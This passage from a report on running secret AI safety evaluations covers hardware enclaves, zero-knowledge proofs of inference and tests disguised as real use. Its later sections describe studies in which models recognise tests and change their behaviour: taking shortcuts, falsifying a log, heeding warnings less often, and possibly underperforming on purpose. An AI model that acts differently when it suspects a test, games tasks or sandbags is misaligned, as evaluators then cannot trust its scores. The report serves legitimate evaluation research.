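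Other methods compare an API with its own past behaviour. Some APIs return the probability the model gave each token. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses these probabilities to detect changes as small as one extra training step. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It searches for prompts whose responses change greatly when the model is altered even slightly, then resends them from time to time. It cost a thirtieth as much as the next-best text-only method.

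All these tests need a trustworthy sample for comparison. Gao and colleagues could run Meta's weights themselves, but nobody outside the company can run a closed model's weights. The institute could instead collect the sample during its own evaluation. While the model is in the enclave, the institute could ask it to pick colours and numbers a few thousand times, and later put the same questions to the public API. Matching counts would be good evidence that customers are getting the tested model, unless the company recognises these odd requests and sends them to the tested model. Miao and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

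### What a hash of the weights leaves out

Customers use a model's weights together with other components. A *system prompt*, text that the company puts in front of every conversation, tells the model how to behave. Filters block some questions and answers, and tools let the model search the web or run programs. Changing these components doesn't change a hash of the weights. If the company tests its model with a filter that blocks questions about pathogens and later removes the filter, the hash stays the same, but the model may now answer questions that the filter blocked during the test.

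Miao and colleagues measured the effect of changing such settings in 26 ways while keeping the model the same. When they told DeepSeek's model to answer in lower case or in a particular data format, it failed at least 99% of the identity checks. GPT-6 Sol failed every check after larger changes, such as a new persona. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier and passed at least 69% of the checks after minor changes. A test based on answers can therefore report a mismatch when only the system prompt is different, whereas a hash of the weights does not detect that change.

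If the company stores the same weights in another format, the hash also changes completely, even though the model behaves almost the same. The prepare protocol helps because the enclave signs a statement that connects the two versions.

The enclave could instead hash a list of everything that affects the answers, including the weights, system prompt, filters, sampling settings and the version of each tool. A signed list would be harder to fake than the developers' declarations that MLCommons partly relies on.

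Such a list would go out of date quickly, because companies adjust their prompts and filters much more often than they release new models. A hash shows that something has changed, but not whether the company corrected a typing error or switched off a safety filter. The institute and the company would have to agree in advance which changes require a new test. Tools outside the enclave are even harder to track, since a web search can return different pages the next day even if the company changes nothing.

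Several vendors want a common format for this kind of record. OPAQUE (2026), which sells software for confidential computing, announced a format called TRACE in August with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. A TRACE record lists the software that ran, the policies the system enforced, the kinds of data involved and the tools an AI agent used. The format builds on existing standards for attestation, software origins and transparency logs, and the Linux Foundation is due to govern it. With a shared format, an auditor could check records from different cloud companies in the same way.

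TRACE is still a proposal from companies that would profit from its success. OPAQUE reports 135,000 downloads of its software library in ten weeks, but this doesn't show how many organisations use it, because automated systems also download such libraries. The announcement is about AI agents used in businesses, and an evaluation would also need a record of the test's commitment and the score. A record with a valid signature could still be wrong, for example if a filter crashes and the approved software still lists it as active.

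## Can a mathematical proof replace trust in the hardware?

A company can prove that a particular model gave a particular answer without showing anyone the weights. Whoever checks the proof relies on mathematics and a program they can inspect, instead of a chip maker's signature. But in the usual design, the company has to see the question to make the proof. Such a proof can therefore replace trust in the hardware when checking the score, but it doesn't keep the institute's 500 questions secret from the company.

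### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Proofs would be pointless if checking one took as long as running the model again. A method named after the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds shows how checking can be faster. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying *matrices*, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose the company claims that

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 51]

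where each semicolon starts a new row. The last number should be 50. The institute can detect the mistake without working out the product:

1. It picks two random numbers, 2 and 5, and uses them to combine the rows of the first matrix: 2 × [1 2] + 5 × [3 4] = [17 24].
2. It uses 17 and 24 to combine the rows of the second matrix: 17 × [5 6] + 24 × [7 8] = [253 294].
3. It uses 2 and 5 to combine the rows of the claimed product: 2 × [19 22] + 5 × [43 51] = [253 299].

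If the claim were true, the last two results would match. The company had to state its answer before it knew the random numbers, so it couldn't arrange for the error to cancel out. If the institute picks each number from 0 to 96, a false product passes at most one time in 97. A second check with new numbers cuts this to one in 9,409.

For matrices this small, checking the product takes 12 multiplications, while computing it takes only 8. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product takes about 69 billion.

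The institute can't use this on a closed model, though, because it would need both matrices, and one of them contains the company's weights.

### From one multiplication to a whole model

Proof systems let the institute check a calculation on numbers it can't see. Many use a method called *sumcheck*. Suppose the company has committed to four secret numbers, 1, 4, 3 and 7, and claims that they add up to 15. This polynomial gives the four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1:

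f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + xy

1. The company sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), which is 5 + 5x. The institute checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 10 = 15.
2. The institute picks x = 4 at random and computes g(4) = 25. The company sends h(y) = f(4, y), which is 9 + 7y. The institute checks that h(0) + h(1) = 9 + 16 = 25.
3. The institute picks y = 6 at random and computes h(6) = 51. The company uses its commitment to show that f(4, 6) really is 51.

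If the company claimed a total of 16, it would have to send a false g, such as 5 + 6x. This false g matches the true one only at x = 0, so at x = 4 the company would have to justify a value of 29 instead of 25. It could keep lying, but it would almost certainly end up with a false value for f at a random point, which the commitment would expose. Each round halves the number of terms left to sum, so a table of a trillion numbers needs 40 rounds.

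Every entry in a matrix product is also a sum, so the company can prove a multiplication in this way. It starts with the model's answer and works backward, turning a claim about each layer into a claim about the one before, until only the question and the committed weights are left to check. Functions such as softmax don't fit this pattern, so many systems handle them with a public table of inputs and outputs, and the company proves that every pair it used is in the table.

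If the random numbers come from a hash of everything the company has sent so far, the company can write the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later. The values in the proof could still reveal something about the weights, so a *zero-knowledge proof* hides those values with random masks.

### The first proofs of test scores

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to benchmark scores. The model's owner publishes a hash of the weights. For each test question, it proves that weights with this hash produce the stated answer. It can then publish all the proofs and answers, or make one further proof that reveals only the accuracy. These are the costs of proving a single output:

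| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit classifier | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB |
| Image generator | 1.1 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB |

For a language model, one output is one token. The company would need 16 days on one machine to prove nanoGPT's one-token answers to 500 questions, though using several machines would shorten the wait. Memory was an even bigger limit, since the file needed to make the proofs took up 219 gigabytes. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that the same software, EZKL, couldn't handle layers more than 512 numbers wide on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. The method in *NanoZK* proves the parts of each layer separately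 instead of making one enormous proof.

South and colleagues assumed that the test questions were public. A company could therefore train its model on them and produce a valid proof that the model scored 100%.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues partly closed this gap in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). Their system also commits to the training data and proves that the model was trained on it. An auditor can then ask for a proof about the data, such as whether it includes a certain copyrighted image. They demonstrated this on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. Proving how a frontier model was trained would be far harder than proving that it produced a few given answers.

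### Proofs for large language models

zkLLM, also from 2024, was the first big step up in size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one inference by Llama-2-7B, which has 28,000 times as many parameters as that nanoGPT. The proof was only 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, a 2025 system, concentrated on the much smaller GPT-2 and proved an inference in under 25 seconds.

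In 2026, two systems produced proofs for models that companies might sell. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved answers from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it had tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, which keeps the computation needed for the proofs manageable.

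| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B |
| Tokens | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Hardware | One RTX PRO 6000 | One H100 |
| Time to prove | 92.5 s | 59 s alone, about 9 s each in batches of 24 |
| Proof size | 141 MB | 19 MB |
| Time to check, one processor core | 19 s | 21 s |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve generates proofs at about 110 tokens per second. If each of the institute's questions, together with its answer, filled 1,024 tokens, all 500 proofs would take about 78 minutes and total 9.4 gigabytes. The company would first need 39 minutes to commit to its weights. The proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model with ordinary software, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested, which is a lot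 for a chat service but little for a 500-question test.

The proofs from *Sable* aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal all of a closed model's weights. The institute would need only 500, but a company is unlikely to accept a method that leaks any information about its weights.

Other claims are harder to assess. The start-up Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, but according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company's announcement includes nothing outsiders can run to check this. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, claims to prove answers from normal, unmodified serving software. In its main reported run, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. The mathematical argument that the version used in that run hides its secrets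 is incomplete.

### What these proofs leave out

A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result, but a model's rounding can vary with the hardware or with how many requests the server handles at once. Sable and FlashProve therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which makes it a slightly different model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a text. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored 1.4 and 1.6 points below the originals.

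The difference between a model and its whole-number version matters when customers want proof that they are getting the tested model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version of the same model. Every reply contained at least one token that the whole-number version would not have ranked highest. A company would therefore have to serve that version to its customers as well. Solberg's software for running it answers a single user as fast as a common 8-bit version, but generates text 21% more slowly for 32 users at once.

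If the company did that, customers could occasionally demand a proof for a past reply, as South and colleagues suggest. Suppose the company secretly used a cheaper model for a tenth of its replies. If it could not predict which replies customers would challenge, 100 random challenges would expose it with 99.997% probability.

A valid proof can also cover less than readers assume. In FlashProve's main benchmark, each proof checked a single token of the reply. An option to check every token made no measurable difference to speed. Even then, Solberg points out, a reply cut short still passes the check. A company could use this to stop an answer about pathogens just before the dangerous step. Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have.

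FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the question, which rules out models that reason at length before answering. Sable handled 16,384 tokens in under seven minutes.

Methods that need less computation check only part of the calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the model's owner splits a calculation by Llama-2-70B into 163 parts, commits to the values at every boundary between them, and proves that five randomly chosen parts were calculated correctly. The proof took 21 minutes on an ordinary processor, after a whole-number calculation that took about 13 hours, judging by its share of the total. If the owner cheated in just one part on a single question, the check would have only a 3% chance of catching it, but an owner who cheated in the same part on all 500 questions would almost certainly be caught.

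*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that checks only a few random paths through the network. The proof takes milliseconds to make, but it contains some of the model's real weights.

Software can also have bugs. Anthropic wrote a computer-checkable mathematical proof of FlashProve's security, which comes with a slow reference program. The fast checking program gave the same results as the reference on every test, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise a match between the paper, the formal proof and the code. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the time a proof takes might reveal something about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left for later.

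### The company still reads the questions

To make any of these proofs, the company runs the model on the question and keeps the results of every layer. South and colleagues say their method could also work with private benchmarks, but they mean private from the public. One of their examples is a company that proves its progress on a test it wrote itself.

The institute could accept this for a test it is about to retire. It would send the 500 questions to the company and receive a proof for each answer, so nobody would need to trust an enclave. It would then replace the questions.

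The minister still couldn't check a FlashProve proof without seeing the question and the answer. The institute, which already has both, could make a second proof showing that it holds valid proofs for all 500 committed questions and that 360 of the answers match the committed key. To make this second proof, the institute would need the proofs it received but not the model's weights.

Proving that a proof is valid means repeating the checker's work inside another proof, which takes a lot of computation. For one 4,096-token proof from Sable, the checker computes about 4.2 million small hashes. Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds to prove each hash, so proving them all would take about 12 seconds. That estimate leaves out the work of committing to the calculation, and the rest of the system hasn't been built yet. If the institute needed a language model to grade the answers, it would have to prove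 the grading as well.

### Hiding the questions and proving the answers

*Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2010) describes a way for a client to hide its data from a server and still check the server's result. The client turns a program into a *garbled circuit*, a network of logic gates in which random labels stand for the zeros and ones. The server can follow the labels through the circuit without learning what they mean. The server reaches exactly one label for each bit of the result, and to fake a different result it would have to guess another long random label. A garbled circuit is normally safe for only one input, so the client also encrypts the labels homomorphically so that it can reuse the circuit.

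The client has to know the program to build the circuit, so in an evaluation the institute would need the model's weights. The circuit would also need well over a trillion gates to produce one token from a model with 8 billion parameters, because each 8-bit multiplication takes a few hundred. The server would have to process every gate under encryption.

A company could instead run its own model on encrypted questions and prove that it did so correctly. This would hide the questions and the weights and make the score verifiable. Nobody has shown it at this scale, but the earlier figures allow a rough estimate of the time needed. The fastest encrypted run of Llama-3-8B on one H100 took 94.5 seconds for a 128-token prompt. If proving that run took 50 times as long as the run itself, as with Sable, proving one token would take about 79 minutes, and proving one-token answers to 500 questions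 would take about 27 days.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes getting some assurance from the encryption itself instead of from a proof. This might work for hidden test questions because a company that can't read them can't single any out. If the institute already knew the model's exact answers to ten harmless questions, it could mix those questions with the real ones and check the company's answers to them. The guarantee is weaker than a proof because the possible attacks depend on the encryption method used. The institute would also need a trustworthy source for the ten answers.

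*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to Meta's model of that name, hides the question while adding almost no work for the server. The user does the small steps, such as softmax, and sends the server only the large multiplications, with a mask added to every number. To multiply 5 by a weight of 3, the user might add a mask of 7 and send 12. The server returns 36, and the user subtracts 3 × 7 = 21, calculated in advance, to get 15. A method related to Freivalds' check, but faster, confirms the server's results. On Qwen2.5-72B, the user's side took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, with the masks prepared beforehand and a very fast link to the server.

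This works only for models with public weights, because the user has to prepare values such as 3 × 7 from the weights. Even if a matrix were secret, the user could work it out by collecting enough inputs and results. Merbaum and colleagues note that a similar system, MOSAIC, also hides the model but doesn't check the results.

For a closed model, it might make more sense to run the proof software inside an enclave. FlashProve needs one 80-gigabyte GPU, the same kind as in the 2026 pilot, and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The enclave would hide the questions from the company, and the proof would protect the score from tampering. If someone later broke the enclave, the questions could leak, but nobody could use a stolen signing key to invent a score.

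### Proving what a website sent

An evaluator can also prove what a company's server sent without the company's help. A recording of an ordinary TLS connection isn't enough, because both ends share the same keys. The evaluator could use its copy of the keys to forge an answer that looks just like one from the server.

DECO, a system that researchers at Cornell University presented in 2020, and the open-source project TLSNotary prevent this by bringing in a notary:

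1. The institute and the notary each hold a share of the keys for the institute's end of the connection. They run that end together with secure multi-party computation, and the server sees an ordinary visitor.
2. The institute receives the encrypted answer and commits to it.
3. The notary then releases what the institute needs to read the answer. The institute can't change the answer, because it committed before it had the full keys.
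4. The institute can reveal part of the conversation, or use a zero-knowledge proof to show a fact about it, and keep the rest hidden.

The notary never sees the conversation in readable form, but the public has to trust it not to conspire with the institute. The joint computation also slows each connection.

With this method, the institute could show a minister that the company's server gave a dangerous answer, without publishing the question. The company couldn't claim that the institute had made up the answer. But the proof can't show which model wrote the answer, and the company still reads the question.

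### The methods compared

The table assumes that the model is closed and that its owner answers the questions.

| Method | Hides the test from the owner | Hides the model from the evaluator | Proves the result | Practical at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | No, the owner only promises not to keep or use it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Secure multi-party computation | Yes, if both sides follow the protocol | Weights yes, architecture usually no | Not without added proofs | No, hundreds of times slower even for small models |
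| Homomorphic encryption | Yes, except for the length of the questions | Mostly, though some designs give out part of the weights | Not without added proofs | No, thousands of times slower |
| Enclaves | Yes, unless someone breaks or physically attacks the chip | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the chip maker's keys are safe | Probably, but pilots have used only one GPU |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | No | Weights yes, architecture usually no | Yes, for a whole-number version of the model | Partly, for short texts at 70 to 95 times the GPU time |

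## Can a test be hidden from the model itself?

To hide a test from a model completely, the institute would have to keep the questions out of the model's training data, prevent the model from recognising them as a test while it answers, and leave no trace of them afterward. Encryption and enclaves help with the first and third of these. Answering a question doesn't change the model's weights, and shutting down the enclave removes any other traces.

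Neither method stops the model from recognising a test. The model has to process a question to answer it, and the wording often shows that it is a test. Using accounts that the company can't link to the institute doesn't help either, since the wording stays the same.

### Why encryption makes no difference

Suppose a toy program answers carefully when a prompt looks like a test and carelessly otherwise. It sets t to 1 if the prompt contains the words "choose A, B, C or D" and to 0 if it doesn't. If 9 stands for a careful answer and 4 for a careless one, the program computes

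f(t) = 4 + 5t

The institute and the company can run this on secret shares that wrap around at 97, as in the earlier example of multi-party computation. The institute's question is multiple-choice, so t is 1. The institute keeps 41 and gives the company 57, which add up to 98 and wrap around to 1. Each side multiplies its share by 5, and the institute adds 4 to its result. After wrapping around, the institute has 15 and the company has 91. These add up to 106, which wraps around to 9, the careful answer. If t had been 0, the company's share would have been 56 and the result 4.

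The company can't tell from its share whether t is 1 or 0, but the test still gets the careful answer. A language model works out something like t for itself from the words of the prompt, and that calculation runs on shares like any other. Homomorphic encryption gives the same result, apart from small approximation errors, because its purpose is to ensure that

decrypt(f computed on encrypt(x)) = f(x)

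for any prompt x. An enclave decrypts the prompt and runs f normally. All these methods change who can read the input but not what the model computes from it. A method that did change the answers would be useless, because the institute would no longer be testing the company's model.

At least one real model seems to behave a little like the toy program. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The figures come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

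### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine frontier models to identify which were from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

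Li and colleagues built a newer collection of 746 transcripts and tested 12 models on it. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Small gaps between models mean little, because using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best wording for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08. All the models tended to judge real conversations with Claude as more natural than those with GPT or Gemini.

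Ordinary benchmarks are even easier to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts in fresh conversations. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's private tests as easily as public ones.

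If a model told test questions from real conversations as accurately as GPT-5.2 did, and misbehaved only in conversations it took for real, it could misbehave in about 95% of real conversations but on no more than five or six of the institute's 500 questions.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, and *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking may even prompt the thought. Researchers therefore also count how often a model mentions a test unprompted in its written reasoning, as Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in models, did with OpenAI in September 2025. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports such counts for part of the training of o3, a reasoning model. OpenAI was rewarding it for solving hard problems and had not yet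 started any safety training. In tests of whether the model would behave properly, the share of runs in which it mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on tests of that kind. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

When a model's reasoning doesn't mention graders or monitors, it is hard to know why. In one scenario, where o3 could falsify a log, the share of runs in which it reasoned about them fell from 54.9% late in that training to 2.7% in the released version, and the share in which it misbehaved fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had merely stopped writing such thoughts down.

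The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the 2024 pilot under an earlier name, found that a model can mention testing less often than another model but be better at recognising tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that, with reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 36.3% of runs and an early version of Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. But when they asked the models directly, Opus was slightly better at picking out the tests.

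The laboratories' reports on their 2026 models mostly show test awareness increasing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier ones. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked at internal signals in transcripts of automated safety tests and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of them. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives earlier figures of 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema mainly objects that the system card doesn't say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

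Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports similar findings for models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The laboratories measure test awareness in different ways, so their percentages can't be used to rank one company's models against another's.

### What models do when they notice

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic found some evidence of this in Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly when the company suppressed the model's internal signals of test awareness.

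OpenAI found the reverse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six heeded the warnings less often in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

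Wrong guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Models that correctly guessed the test was about heeding warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task succeeded only 22.8% of the time, apparently because they took the warning for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told models the correct purpose, the success rate rose, and when they gave a wrong one, it fell. Saying only that this was an evaluation had no significant effect, but that result is weaker than it looks because most of the models had already worked out that they were being evaluated.

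The institute therefore can't correct its score by assuming that a model always scores better when it recognises a test. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) also suggests that models behave worse in obvious tests. It reports that deceptive answers fell by about 25% and refusals rose by about 13% when test prompts were reworded to resemble real use.

A test can still measure a model's ability well when the model recognizes it, as long as the model does its best on anything that looks like an exam. But a model might deliberately underperform because it expects a high score to have consequences, such as a delayed release. An institute that saw a low score on its pathogen questions would then underestimate the model's ability.

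### Making a test look ordinary

Some clues that a model is being tested are easy to remove. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used to warn models in a hacking test that if they looked up solutions online, "you will fail the interview". CAISI has since replaced this warning with plainly labelled rules for the sake of clarity, but the rules may look just as much like a test. CAISI also runs its programming tests without internet access to stop models from finding the answers, but a model that tries and fails to download a common software package has another clue. An enclave that blocks outside connections has the same problem.

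Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the task from clues in the surroundings, such as fake files or an implausible user. To separate the two, they took tasks that their own staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had another model simulate the user and the files. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. Even the best model was right only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But when the simulated task included an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could still pick out the test, because the task itself was suspicious even though the surroundings were convincing.

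In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) use more computing power on each step of a simulation. The simulator drafts several versions of the next message. A copy of the model under test criticises them, the simulator revises them, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. For programming tasks, they also run the model in the same software customers use, with the same system prompt and tool descriptions.

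*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) instead starts with a real, published programming session, cuts it off partway through, and has a simulator write the next few turns. In one scenario, the model's own login fails while a colleague's login details sit in a nearby file. Of 900 tests, only five contained any suggestion that the model suspected a test, and none contained a definite statement that it was one. In one of the five, Kimi K3 flagged an invented file hash that looked fake.

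An agent may read files or query a database hundreds of times in one task, and an unreleased model can't safely do this on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model invent the results that the agent's tools would return. They gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from the same date, examples of past results and read-only network access.

In all three studies, a model looked at one simulated and one real transcript and chose the more realistic. A rate of 50% means it couldn't tell them apart:

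| Method | Model that judged | Simulation chosen, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, drafting and criticism | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Lim and Neo, start of a real session | One from the simulator's family | 29% | 42% |
| Williams and colleagues, better tool results | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 49.5% |

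The rows aren't comparable because the judges and the real transcripts differ. Lim and Neo's 42% is better than it looks, since the judge chose the untouched real sessions only 43% of the time. But they based their simulations on just ten sessions, and their judge was not the model under test, which might have noticed more.

The institute could run this kind of check on its own questions before using them. It would need enough pairs, because with 100 pairs, a result of 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 60%. It would also need real conversations for comparison, which the company has. The two sides could run the check inside an enclave, where the institute loads its questions, the company loads a sample of its logs, and only the rate comes out.

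### Tests made from real conversations

The most direct way to make a test look like real use is to take it from real use. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations:

1. They picked a random user message from recent traffic and kept the conversation up to that point.
2. They had the new model write the next reply.
3. They used automatic graders to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and predicted how common each would be after release.
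4. After the release, they ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the rates.

On three measures of test awareness, the rates in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the method had predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts covering the same categories. For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The method's largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

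Testing with real conversations risks exposing private information, because people tell chatbots about their health, money and families. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attachments, so the test doesn't represent those uses. Even with names removed, a user who mentions a rare illness and a job in a small town could still be recognisable.

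OpenAI's researchers could do this without handing the conversations to anyone else, but an outside institute would have to read private messages. This reverses the usual secrecy problem, since the company has the inputs that the evaluator mustn't see. An enclave could help too, by running the institute's grader on the company's conversations and releasing only the rates.

Otherwise, the institute could use public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data, but they were still right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time.

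Making a test realistic can conflict with keeping its questions out of training data. A company may train on the same conversations it later uses for testing, and anyone can train on WildChat. This matters less when the institute is looking for bad behaviour, since the new model still has to write its own reply, than when it is marking answers against a key. For a test of knowledge, the institute would do better to write new questions in the style of real ones.

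### Rare dangers and better models

The behaviour that most worries the institute is rare in ordinary conversations. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate afterward. This works only if the traffic contains suitable conversations, which may not be true if a new model can do things nobody has yet asked a chatbot to do.

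An evaluator can write the dangerous scenario itself, but the model may find it suspicious. Souly and colleagues argue that this doesn't invalidate the test if the same request would look equally suspicious in real use. That is reasonable for an attacker who openly asks how to culture a pathogen. But the argument doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions, which no attacker would use, or to attackers who disguise the request as routine laboratory work. The institute should therefore test the disguised wording too.

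Making a test more realistic can also change what it measures. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that their more realistic simulations strayed further from the intended scenario. GPT-5.5 showed worrying behaviour less often in them, partly because they left out the blunt orders and documented wrongdoing that had led it to take drastic action, such as emailing a regulator. An evaluator who looked only at the lower rate might wrongly conclude that the model had become safer.

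A harder objection is that better models will recognize even better-disguised tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Newer models can also write better simulations, and Ahlqvist and colleagues made tests more realistic by using more computing power. But even with that help, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the real transcript 93% of the time, so detection seems to be ahead of disguise, at least for simulations built from scratch.

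A test can still be useful for comparing models that recognise it. OpenAI found that models that scored higher on its test of whether they heed warnings also tended to do better in real use, even though the test understated how well they all behaved. This helps someone choosing between models, but the institute is judging only one model.

Developers could instead try to make recognition harmless. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. An evaluator can check this by sending the same task with and without a line that announces a test, as peralice did. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one proves little if the model had already recognised the unlabelled version as a test. Comparing the test with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids that weakness. But it requires the company's logs, and the institute can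 do it only after customers have started using the model.

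## Which evaluations fit inside a sealed environment?

An enclave suits a test that needs nothing from outside once it has started and ends in a short result. Many safety tests need more than that. This table runs from the easiest kind to seal to the hardest:

| Kind of test | What leaves the enclave | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, marked by a program | A score | Whoever the two sides choose |
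| Fixed questions, marked by people | Every answer | The evaluator's staff |
| Long tasks with tools | Every request to a tool outside the enclave | Whoever runs the tool |
| Inspection of the model's internals | Measurements of its hidden states | The evaluator |
| Any test of a model too big for one machine | Intermediate results, on the cables between machines | Anyone who taps the cables, unless the machines encrypt the traffic |

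### Answers that people have to read

Schnabl and colleagues have already run fixed benchmarks in an enclave. Written answers about pathogens are harder to evaluate there because somebody has to judge them. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI's staff judged them outside the enclave. The company never sees these answers, but they usually reveal the questions, so AVERI has to guard its own computers as carefully as it guards the test.

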